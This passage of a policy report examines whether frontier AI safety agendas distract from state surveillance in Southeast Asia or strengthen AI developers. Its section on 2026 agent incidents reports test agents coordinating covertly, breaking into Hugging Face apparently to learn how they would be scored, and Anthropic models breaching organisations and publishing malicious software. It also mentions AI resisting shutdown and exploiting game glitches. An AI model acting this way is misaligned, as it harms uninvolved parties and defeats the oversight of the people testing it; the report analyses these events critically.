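The TUC organised the letter with two other British organisations, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. Announcements by the TUC, Cantwell-Corn (*AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*) and UNI Global Union together name about 20 signatories, none of them Southeast Asian. The announcements omit most of the signatories, so a group from the region may have signed, but nobody should attribute the letter's view to one without finding its name on the full list. Access Now and Amnesty International signed, but they are global organisations, so their support is weak evidence of regional opinion. A separate civil society statement has about a dozen signatories, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society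 groups in statement calling for regulation*, and none is a Southeast Asian organisation.

The letter's signatories made a fairly mild claim, that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". They were not asking Sunak to ignore the future. Individual organisations went further. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group said that the focus on apocalyptic risks obscured the way British government bodies were already exposing citizens to error and bias. In Amnesty International's *Global UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), Damini Satija, who headed its work on algorithmic accountability, objected to a summit led by talk of existential threats "at the expense of" the people whom AI harms most today. Her phrase implies the central claim of the distraction argument, that attention to one group's fears leaves another group worse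 off.

### Does the argument hold?

The distraction argument makes four claims: politicians, officials and journalists have limited attention; extinction warnings use up some of it; the resulting rules leave out what states do to people; and people whom governments are harming now therefore end up with less protection than they would otherwise have had. The argument needs all four to be true, but critics often assert them together. In Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, human rights advocates write that the concept of AI safety currently "serves as a distraction" from AI's unequal effects. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential-risk thesis an "ideological distraction" from corporate surveillance and the concentration of computing power.

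In the short run, a parliamentary committee has a limited number of sitting days, but the share it gives to AI can grow. Suppose a committee spends ten days a year on AI, all of them on present harms. If extinction warnings take up four of those days, six are left for present harms. If the warnings instead alarm the committee into setting aside twenty days for AI, and it spends eight on extinction, present harms get twelve. A large legislature might respond either way. A small organisation such as SAFEnet cannot hire three more people whenever a new subject becomes urgent, so any week it spends answering a consultation on frontier models is taken from its other work.

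### What the experiments found

Whether extinction warnings distract people from other worries is partly a psychological question, and researchers have tested it. An essay in Noema argues that concentrating on a rogue superintelligence "could distract" regulators and the public from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. The Center for AI Safety hoped its *Statement on AI Risk* would "open up discussion" of the most severe dangers.

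In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards. Depending on their group, participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate harms, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. Participants then said how much various risks worried them.

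Participants who read catastrophe headlines became more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about immediate harms, so the headlines did not distract them from those harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential risks in general.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry. It is weaker evidence about legislators, because a survey participant can worry about two things at once, but a minister who spends a morning on frontier models has less time for spyware. Participants did not have to choose between bills or budgets. They also read only a few headlines in one sitting, while politicians have heard these warnings for more than three years, often in person from the heads of AI companies. A better test would compare how many hearings, staff and drafting hours legislators gave to surveillance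 before and after the warnings of May 2023.

The results may not carry over to Southeast Asia either. Fear of data theft was unusually common there in 2021, so extinction warnings might displace present worries even less than they did in Britain. But where governments discourage reporting on police surveillance, stories about rogue AI could make up a larger share of what people read about AI. Only an experiment in the region would show which effect is stronger.

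### The police camera and the computing threshold

Some of the duties that the European Union's AI Act places on frontier developers do nothing about police surveillance. These duties apply only to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

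Now suppose a police force wants to identify protesters from camera footage. It could use a model like the one that Deng, Guo and colleagues described in *ArcFace* (2019), a widely used method of face recognition. They trained it in 180,000 steps on batches of 512 face images, so it processed about 92 million images, counting repeats. Their large, 100-layer network needs about 24 billion operations to process one image, according to a commonly cited figure. Training takes roughly three times as much, because the computer must also work out how to adjust the network after each batch. The total is therefore:

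92 million × 24 billion × 3 ≈ 6.6 × 10^18 operations

The threshold is about 1.5 million times that amount. A commercial supplier probably uses more data and a larger network, but even with a thousand times as much computing, its model would be below the threshold by a factor of about 1,500.

The model only recognises faces, so it is not a general-purpose model and would not fall under these duties even if it used more computing. The European Commission can place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk category, but only if it is general-purpose, so lowering the threshold would not help the protesters. If the police used a frontier model instead, the duties would require its developer to assess whether the model is dangerous, but not whether the police had a lawful reason to identify anyone.

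The claim that frontier rules omit state abuses is correct about these duties but not about the AI Act as a whole. Another part of the Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in certain serious crimes. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or camera footage. Police who search recorded footage for a suspect with facial recognition will generally need approval from a judge or an independent authority, but this rule is one of the provisions on high-risk systems, which legislators have postponed. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review (2026), gives December 2027 as the first of the new dates.

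The Act's history also counts against the distraction argument. The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, already restricted police use of facial recognition, and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later. In June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, the European Parliament voted to ban live facial recognition in public entirely, so the statement evidently didn't keep it from addressing surveillance. The exceptions returned during negotiations with national governments because they wanted their police to have the technology, which had little to do with extinction.

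The EU AI Act's limits on police use do not bind Thai police, so they do not protect a protester in Bangkok. A Southeast Asian government that copied only the Act's rules for frontier models would add no limits on its own cameras. California's 2025 law on frontier developers has this gap, since it sets duties for companies but contains no rules for police cameras.

### Who loses protection?

It is difficult to show that people in Southeast Asia would have had more protection from state abuses without the extinction warnings. Prosecutors were using Indonesia's electronic information law against internet users more than a decade before the 2023 extinction statement, and Telenor left Myanmar a year before it. Governments also have a simpler reason to leave the police out of AI laws, since they bought the surveillance systems and want to keep using them.

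Nacional (2026) reports in *Civil society pushes for rights-based digital future in ASEAN* that the groups launched a paper in Manila on ASEAN's digital policies. They found that the policies overemphasise economic efficiency and do little to promote human rights. If another priority displaced human rights in those policies, it was economic growth rather than extinction risk.

The distraction argument is more plausible for international meetings and donors. A two-day summit has limited time and few seats, and a foundation that moves a grant from digital rights to AI safety leaves a digital rights group with less money. Evidence that a group in Jakarta or Manila had lost funding this way would make the argument much stronger.

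Calling extinction warnings a "distraction" also implies that they don't deserve attention. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of modern AI, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If he is even roughly right, extinction risk deserves time even if that leaves less for other problems, because people in Southeast Asia would die too. If the chance is one in a million, it deserves much less time. Such estimates are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases, but the signatories of the Bletchley letter were also making an estimate when they called the risk "remote".

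A rights group can avoid this dispute by accepting that extinction is a serious possibility and still spending its next hour on Khariq Anhar, the student activist in Riau. Well-funded institutes are already testing frontier models, while few people will defend him. That is a better reason for a small group to say little about extinction than the claim that extinction warnings caused the abuses it works on. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation, takes a related position. It regards the long-term risks of powerful AI as serious, but thinks that governance suffers when superintelligence gets "outsized attention".

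### Why poorer countries might care about frontier AI

Some researchers reply that frontier AI will make the abuses worse. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024), a paper for a Canadian think tank, makes the most detailed case. Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, which studies AI safety from an African perspective, and is affiliated with Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the paper is not a Southeast Asian view, though it uses Myanmar as an example. The researchers use "highly capable AI" to mean systems they expected within five to ten years that could match people at economically valuable mental work and pursue long-term goals with little supervision.

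The researchers describe six dangers, each of which depends on a weakness that many poorer countries share. Countries that compete through cheap labour could lose that advantage, starting with outsourced work such as telemarketing and computer support. The Philippines, with its large call-centre industry, fits this description closely. Armed groups could carry out larger attacks that are harder to trace, and might get help with biological weapons. Governments could become more repressive. People who trust technology and have had little schooling might be easier to manipulate, and models trained mostly on Western material could further marginalise other cultures. Developers might also fail to give an AI system the goals they intended. Such a system could resist being switched off and acquire resources to reach its own goals, which the researchers think could end in mass death or even extinction.

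The argument that AI could aid repression should interest Southeast Asian rights groups most. A government that wants to monitor thousands of critics now needs many people, some of whom may refuse orders or turn against their leaders. AI agents could watch critics continuously, block what they write and send them threats. If the government could control the agents, they would be less likely than soldiers or police to disobey on grounds of conscience. A ruler who depends less on other people's obedience may be harder to remove. On this account, anyone who ignores frontier AI because of present state abuses overlooks tools that the same state may use next.

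Abungu and colleagues also disagree with many rights advocates about method. They argue that general concern about AI is not enough and that governments need experts who study highly capable systems specifically. EngageMedia advised lawmakers in 2023 to treat AI as part of existing human rights problems, and the advocates writing in Just Security see no need for a wholly new approach where AI makes familiar abuses faster and larger. Much of this disagreement depends on whether a large enough change in scale creates a different problem. The right to privacy does not change when the police get better software, but rules on following suspects work partly because following people is expensive. A rule that restrains a police force able to watch 50 people may fail when the same force can watch everyone.

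The paper is weaker on what civil society should do. It recommends that poorer countries form coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments, and that researchers and civil society groups add to the pressure. But it describes civil society in these countries as often underfunded or co-opted by governments. Its case for special attention from poorer countries rests mainly on the first five dangers, since extinction would kill people in rich countries just as surely.

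Ee and Kraprayoon, analysts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, make a narrower argument about Southeast Asia in a February 2025 piece for Brookings. Their main concern is crime. Scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos cheat people around the world. Hundreds of thousands of people work in these centres, many of them trafficking victims, according to a UN estimate that Ee and Kraprayoon cite. AI lets a scammer hold several conversations at once and imitate a voice or face. Agents that can run a whole scam could let the centres expand much further, although in one early test such agents succeeded only 36% of the time. Ee and Kraprayoon also mention terrorist groups in Indonesia and the Philippines, and Chinese espionage against ASEAN governments.

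A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a less common language, so poor testing in Khmer or Burmese can leave a weakness that criminals anywhere can use. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want safety institutes to work with people who know the region's languages and criminal networks.

They show, without appealing to extinction, that frontier safety is relevant to Southeast Asia. They do less to answer the argument that extinction warnings distract from state abuses, because they mostly blame criminals, terrorists and foreign spies. A rights group in Cambodia might agree with everything they say and still ask what the Cambodian government will do with the same tools. Their description of AI's abilities also soon became outdated. They wrote that AI systems were of limited use in cyber operations, but within 18 months AI agents had broken into several organisations.

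### What the agents did in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computer systems. According to METR's August investigation, the roughly 700 agents that took part were from a group of about 1,200 that had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would be scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

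Anthropic disclosed similar failures later that month. Three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during security tests that began as early as April, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The company had set up the tests incorrectly. One model also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

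These incidents show that developers can lose control of AI agents in an ordinary, limited sense. The agents entered systems without authorisation, and at OpenAI they cooperated although the test was supposed to prevent it. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were responsible. The people harmed had no part in the tests, which weakens the idea that loss of control is only a future problem. The incidents also complicate the case for more safety testing, since the harm happened during tests of dangerous abilities.

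The July events are much weaker evidence about extinction, because existential risk involves a permanent loss and the loss in July lasted days. To threaten humanity's survival, agents would have to keep operating after their developer tried to stop them, obtain their own computers and money, and defeat the governments that came after them. They would also need the ability and some reason to kill everyone, or to do something that had that effect. The July agents appear to have been seeking information about a test, and OpenAI was able to act against them once it knew what had happened.

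The incidents should still change some people's estimates. Suppose someone had thought there was a 50% chance that agents would ever escape a test and attack outsiders, and a 1% chance of extinction by a route that began with such an escape. Now that she knows escapes happen, her estimate for that route doubles to 2% if her view of the later steps stays the same. She might raise it further if the agents' cooperation surprised her, or lower it if the companies' response impressed her.

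The motive also matters. Wanting to understand a scoring system sounds harmless, but safety advocates have long warned that an AI system might do damage while pursuing a mundane goal. Abungu and colleagues give the example of a system that wins a game by exploiting glitches instead of playing well. The July attack fits that pattern on a larger scale, but it is not evidence of whether a system that could resist being switched off would behave the same way.

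For rights groups, the same incidents raise a more familiar worry. Software that can break into a company's network on its own might also be able to break into an activist's phone, and a security service could do harm with it while keeping it fully under control. Pegasus already gives governments that kind of access, but they have to buy it from a specialist supplier, and researchers have sometimes identified the victims. If capable agents made such intrusions cheap, a government could target many more people, and Basit's fear that attackers will use AI to erase the evidence would become more pressing.

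## Do frontier safety agendas strengthen AI developers?

The argument that frontier safety agendas strengthen AI developers combines three claims: that developers gain authority because governments depend on their expertise, that their voluntary promises delay binding law, and that safety rules protect the few companies able to comply. Each could be true without the others. Southeast Asian rights groups often complain about corporate influence, but usually over ASEAN's digital policies, trade or social media, so most of their statements apply only indirectly to frontier safety.

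### Who has the expertise?

An official who wants to regulate a frontier model has to learn what it can do, and the model's developer knows the most about that. The developer runs the first tests, chooses which results to publish and employs many of the people who can interpret them. If officials adopt the developer's definition of a dangerous ability because they have no other definition, the company has helped write the rules without anyone acting improperly.

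The best-documented regional case of companies commenting on AI rules is ASEAN's voluntary guide. In October 2023, *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* described a confidential draft that Reuters had seen. Three sources said the draft was going to technology companies for feedback. Meta, IBM and Google had received it. Unlike the European Union's AI Act, the draft named no unacceptable uses of AI, and it left the details of risk assessment to companies and local regulators. An IBM vice-president said he was pleased that it resembled voluntary American guidelines. After publishing the final guide, ASEAN (2024) described it to companies as "business-friendly" in a bulletin, and Microsoft served as "knowledge partner" at a dialogue promoting it.

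This shows that companies had early access, but not that they changed the text. The draft was already lenient when Reuters saw it, and proving influence would require comparing the versions before and after the companies commented. Companies were also not the only outsiders trying to persuade ASEAN, since European officials had toured Asia that year to promote their own approach. The governments had their own reasons for light rules, too. Senior officials in three ASEAN countries told Reuters that the EU had moved to regulate before anyone fully understood AI's harms and benefits. LSE's *Southeast Asia Artificial Intelligence Governance Guide in Formation* (2024) similarly interprets the ASEAN guide as following the region's development interests without taking any great power's side.

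The draft guide warned about deepfakes, impersonation and misinformation. It was not a frontier safety measure either, and companies would probably have wanted to comment on it even if no one had raised the risk of human extinction.

ASEAN's bulletin cites the success of the EU's data protection regulation to defend rules based on broad principles. That is an odd example for a voluntary guide, because the regulation is binding and lets authorities fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

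Companies do not always see drafts either. In *GNI Recommendations on the Proposed ASEAN Guidelines*, the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes both technology companies and rights groups, asked ASEAN to publish its full draft rules for digital platforms and allow more time for comments. ASEAN's general habit of drafting in private may explain some of what looks like corporate privilege.

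For frontier models, the best reply to the expertise claim is that outsiders can acquire the expertise. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to frontier companies, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this and OpenAI said it would follow, according to *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel. The evaluators would also have the right to publish their findings, as Li Jia of Singapore Management University explains in CNA's *‘Trading chaos for reliability’*. Regulators who read them would depend less on the developer's account.

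Amodei's evaluators could publish their findings but could not stop a release. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died when two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019. Boeing's expertise had given it too much authority over certification, but regulators still had the power to ground the plane, and they used it. Few governments have a comparable power over a frontier model.

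### What the region's groups propose

*Rights at the Core*, a briefing paper by five organisations on ASEAN's digital policies, recommends less influence for companies and more for civil society. Oxfam credits nine authors, including Darika Bamrungchok of Access Now and Phet Sayo of EngageMedia. The organisations' announcement does not name the groups they consulted at the Kuala Lumpur assembly and elsewhere, so it does not show that SAFEnet or Sinar Project supports every recommendation.

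The authors urge the ASEAN Secretariat to put people's welfare above corporate interests on AI, and they object to civil society's exclusion. Cornelius Damar Hanung of FORUM-ASIA, one of the authors, said that civil society was "largely absent" from talks on cybersecurity, according to Nacional. He blamed the talks' focus on economic stability and a tendency to treat cybersecurity as a defence matter. So even here, governments' priorities kept the groups out at least as much as corporate lobbying did.

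Some rights defenders would accept a role for companies in regulation if civil society had one too. In August 2025, defenders from the region met a representative of Meta and proposed that platforms and civil society share in regulating online content, according to the International Commission of Jurists (ICJ). They also wanted people, not just AI, to guide decisions about what to remove.

The briefing paper's main institutional proposal is a regional framework for AI that respects human rights and the environment. The ASEAN Intergovernmental Commission on Human Rights would develop it in consultation with civil society. Daily Tribune's *Civil society groups urge rights-based digital policies across ASEAN* (2026) lists the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights among the standards that the authors want ASEAN to uphold. Unlike the human rights covenants, these principles set out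 what companies should do to avoid harming people.

But the principles do not bind companies, and the commission is weak. Governments appoint its members, it works by consensus, and it cannot rule on individual complaints. A framework from it would probably be as voluntary as ASEAN's existing AI guide. Hanung himself says in Oxfam's launch statement that ASEAN has persistently lacked effective implementation. A rights-centred framework could still help a national group argue for a law, but it would not compel developers to do anything.

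The paper also calls for guidelines on a right to opt out of AI-powered technologies and services, and reports finding none in ASEAN's documents. If a public hospital in Cebu used an AI system to decide which patients see a doctor first, for example, a patient who opted out could ask a nurse to decide instead. This would take some authority from the developer and the hospital, provided that the hospital still had enough nurses. An opt-out is much less useful against a system that acts on everyone at once, such as a police camera at a protest, or against a catastrophe in Cebu caused by a model in California.

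These proposals would limit AI companies' power, but the authors did not present them as an answer to frontier safety rules. Their complaint about "corporate interests" is evidence that regional groups distrust the companies, but only weak evidence that these groups think the safety agenda makes the companies more powerful.

### Do promises delay laws?

Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) argue in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that voluntary promises made at AI summits can delay binding law by giving politicians something to point to when voters ask what they have done about AI. They wrote for the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, so this is a global source rather than a Southeast Asian one. They argue that summits make voluntary regimes look legitimate and can create an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. At the Seoul summit in 2024, for example,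 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within limits they had set themselves.

Deshmukh and colleagues add that such promises cover a narrow range of future risks from the most advanced systems and do much less about labour, competition or children's safety. They also observe that technology executives attend the summits but ignore other international forums on AI. This fits the developer-power argument well, since a company would prefer a forum where it is asked for promises.

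AI developers can drop their safety promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for its models. It then said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic had a reason to change its policy, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But the same reason will apply whenever a pause would set a company back, which is when the public most needs one.

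In September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. The Associated Press (2026) headlined its report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier that month that he would welcome federal safety standards. The companies got an accord instead, but Trump had already been dismissing calls for guardrails, so he might have blocked a law anyway.

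Other jurisdictions have nonetheless adopted binding rules. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order a provider to withdraw one from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 20 billion dollars could therefore be fined up to 600 million dollars. California's 2025 law is also binding, but its maximum penalty is 1 million dollars per violation. New York has also passed a law on frontier developers, and Illinois has passed one on audits.

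Safety advocates supported some of these limits and asked for stronger ones. The March 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and for a government moratorium if companies did not stop quickly. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored a California bill that would have required outside audits and let the state's attorney general sue developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The Center had also organised the best-known statement on extinction risk, so it was seeking enforceable law against the wishes of companies whose leaders had signed its statement. This is the strongest reply to the claim that the safety agenda serves developers, but it concerns only safety advocates, and the companies may still use the agenda for their own purposes.

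It is harder to establish whether the promises delayed the laws. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which the leading companies were already doing voluntarily. That practice may have made the law easier to pass, in which case the promises sped up binding law. But the law is also weaker than the one the governor vetoed a year earlier, and it started from what companies were willing to do.

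On 27 February 2026, two days before Vietnam's AI law was due to take effect, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google openly requested an 18-month moratorium. *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026) reports that the law took effect on 1 March anyway, though it already gave existing systems 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. The association argued that companies needed time, and it did not need to invoke extinction or a safety framework to do so.

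### Who can afford the rules?

Safety rules could protect large developers from smaller competitors because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If testing, legal advice and security cost each developer 10 million dollars a year, a company with revenue of 20 billion dollars would spend 0.05% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with revenue of 20 million dollars would spend half. The smaller company might then close or sell itself to the larger one.

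Legislators have tried to prevent this by exempting smaller developers. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations does this, and SEA-LION, a family of language models that Singapore built for Southeast Asian languages, shows how high it is. The larger of its first models had about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. It learned from about 980 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

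6 × 7 billion × 980 billion ≈ 4.1 × 10^22 operations

The threshold is about 240 times higher, so that model would not be subject to the frontier duties even if Singapore offered it in Europe. California's 2025 law sets an even higher threshold of 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. Rules like these burden the largest companies and spare small ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true.

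The companies' lobbying also counts against the view that frontier rules mainly benefit them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the vetoed California bill, which they should have welcomed if it was likely to shut out their competitors without much burden on themselves. They may, however, have misjudged their interests, or disliked the threat of lawsuits more than they feared small rivals.

In Southeast Asia, the claim that safety agendas strengthen AI developers is more convincing for models that developers release for others to modify. Later versions of SEA-LION build on models from Google and Alibaba, because adapting an existing model costs far less than training one. Once a developer has published a model, it cannot take it back or watch how people use it. If safety rules made the developer responsible for every later misuse, it would have good reason to stop publishing, and a laboratory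 in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur would have to rent access on the developer's terms. The rules would then give developers more power over countries that could never have trained a frontier model themselves.

Open models do not fully remove that dependence. Deshmukh and colleagues warn about "openwashing", in which a company uses a loose claim of openness to hide that others still rely on its infrastructure. A university that can modify a model still needs chips to run it and has to wait for the original developer to publish a better model. Safety advocates can reply that once a dangerous model is public, criminals, including the region's scam centres, have it too. The choice between these risks depends on how dangerous the model is, which the companies often know best, so the problem of expertise returns.

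### The developers' calls to slow down

In 2026 the developers themselves began asking for limits. On 28 July more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help slow the release of the most advanced models, according to CNA's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* (2026). On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for companies and governments to "pace the frontier". He cited security breaches at Anthropic and that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. The heads of Microsoft and Google DeepMind broadly agreed too but made no specific commitments, according to Bond's *AI CEOs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

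Besides outside evaluators, Amodei wants the leading companies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from the United States and other democracies. He also wants agreements with authoritarian governments. He thinks the easiest to reach would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that can build better versions of itself would be the hardest.

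A simple example shows why people can read these calls in opposite ways. Suppose two companies each make a profit of 10 if both race, and 12 if both slow down, because they then spend less on training. If only one slows down, it makes 4 and its rival makes 15. Each company makes more profit by racing whatever the other does, so neither will slow down alone, although both would gain from an agreement to slow down.

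The agreement to slow down is good for everyone else if it also makes a disaster less likely. Otherwise, it reduces competition between the two companies at their customers' expense. The companies would ask for the same agreement in either case, which is why competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. It is also why Li told CNA that common standards among the leading companies would need antitrust exemptions, as well as government participation that does not yet exist.

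Anthropic's change of policy in February also fits both readings. A company would refuse to pause alone and then ask everyone to pause together whether it cared about safety but feared losing its lead, or simply wanted to keep its lead. In *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, Murphy (2026) reports that some critics favor the second reading and argue that the proposed rules would secure Anthropic's position against smaller rivals.

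The costs that developers accept are better evidence than their essays. Altman said OpenAI would delay the stock market listing it had been planning for 2026, which could be expensive, though a company may have several reasons to postpone a listing. Investors seem to have taken the calls to slow down seriously. Rappler's *AI-linked Asian stocks slump after top lab CEOs call for slowing down* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that shares linked to AI fell sharply in early Asian trading on 14 September. Those falls hurt shareholders in companies connected to the AI boom, so they are little evidence of whether the developers would gain or lose.

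The terms of any agreement would be more informative. An agreement would be hard to use as a cartel if governments set the limits, outsiders chose the evaluators, and newcomers could release models after passing the same tests. An agreement that let today's leading developers set the pace and decide who counts as responsible would do much of what the critics fear. Amodei's commitment to evaluators who may publish their findings is closer to the first kind. His proposed limits on progress could fit either kind, because he has left open how companies and governments would set them.

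Coverage in Southeast Asia has focused on businesses and users. CNA spoke to academics and people in the industry, who expected longer testing, smaller releases and little effect on ordinary customers. None of them represented a rights group. No Southeast Asian rights group is known to have responded to the September calls in English, though one may have done so in another language.

### Extraction and the ability to refuse

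AI developers would have considerable power over Southeast Asia even without a frontier safety agenda. Elina Noor, a Malaysian scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, has described the sources of much of this power. She does not speak for a rights group, though some groups use similar language about colonialism.

Noor argues that AI takes resources from the region at several stages. In APLN's *AI Competition in Southeast Asia*, she calls AI systems "profoundly extractive" and questions the growing number of data centres in a region vulnerable to climate change. When the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that developers could get strong results with less computing, she asked whether the region needed so many data centres. According to The Jakarta Post, she told a forum in Jakarta that manufacturers' waste from AI hardware often ends up in South and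 Southeast Asia and parts of Africa. She warned that "we are actively colonizing ourselves", which puts some of the responsibility on the region's own governments and businesses.

She finds bias along the same supply chain. The data used to train a model can shape how people see the world, and decisions about where to put a mine, a factory or its waste can favour the people who control the technology. Building a model in Indonesian or Khmer does not solve this. A model trained on old texts that demean a minority may repeat their insults, even if its Malay is fluent. Noor (2025) argues that language carries the social and political relations of the people who use it, so developers also need to filter out inherited biases and draw on indigenous knowledge.

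Her remedy is the "ability to say no", including a community's ability to refuse to hand over its data. This goes further than the briefing paper's right to opt out, which mainly protects people as users. If a village refused to supply recordings of its language, that would affect what a developer could build, which a villager opting out of a chatbot would not do.

If Noor is right, most frontier safety rules do not affect the main sources of developers' power. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons does not change who owns the data centre or where the hardware waste goes. Macquarie University's *Southeast Asia’s costly AI bargain with US tech giants* describes another source of control, American law, which can reach data held by an American company even when the servers are in Southeast Asia. A government that required such a company to store citizens' data locally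 would therefore have less control over the data than it might expect. These points support the view that developers have too much power, but they weaken the claim that the safety agenda gave it to them.

Trade rules may do more to protect developers than safety rules do. At a webinar on ASEAN's proposed digital economy agreement, unions and advocates warned that the agreement could limit governments' ability to regulate AI, partly by protecting source code, according to Biometric Update's *Civil society groups question ASEAN’s digital economy pact*. Such clauses usually stop governments from requiring companies to hand over a program's source code before they can sell it. Without a clear exception for regulators, a clause could also hinder inspections of AI systems. The organisers, who wanted to "disrupt the big tech agenda", could not check the wording because ASEAN had not released the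 text. A frontier safety law that gave inspectors access to models would work against such a clause and reduce developers' control.

Governments in the region can already refuse some products. Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, on 10 January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. The three governments said they would restore access once the companies had better safeguards, according to CNA's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance*. CNA's *‘It felt dehumanising’* reports that Musk's platform X announced measures on 14 January to stop Grok from undressing people in photographs, though Britain was also investigating by then. Governments that have long blocked pornography and gambling sites can block a chatbot fairly easily,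 but they would find it much harder to refuse a model that ministries and hospitals already depended on.

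## What have the groups gained from AI summits and UN talks?

Governments that cannot refuse a frontier model on their own could try to agree on terms together. Since 2023, they have met to do this mainly at the AI summits. Southeast Asian rights groups have gained contacts, some travel money and places at nearby events from these meetings. None of the groups appears on the official lists for the first two summits, and no line in any final text is known to have come from them.

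The region's governments have had more access, though that access has been uneven. Official documents are the safest guide to who agreed to what. The UK government (2023) names the countries represented at Bletchley Park in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. The two main texts from the Seoul summit are a short declaration by leaders, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and a separate statement by ministers, whose signatories the UK government lists in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi declaration.

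| Government | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul leaders, 2024 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Philippines | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cambodia | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thailand | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Myanmar | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Brunei, Laos, Malaysia, Timor-Leste and Vietnam are on none of the lists of governments that endorsed the summit declarations. Some may have attended without endorsing. About 118 countries took part in New Delhi, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*, but only 90 endorsed the declaration, so Malaysia, Thailand or Vietnam may have been there. Governments can also endorse a declaration late, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024. But because Malaysia is not on the lists, the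 Centre for Independent Journalism and Sinar Project have no summit promise to quote back to their government.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

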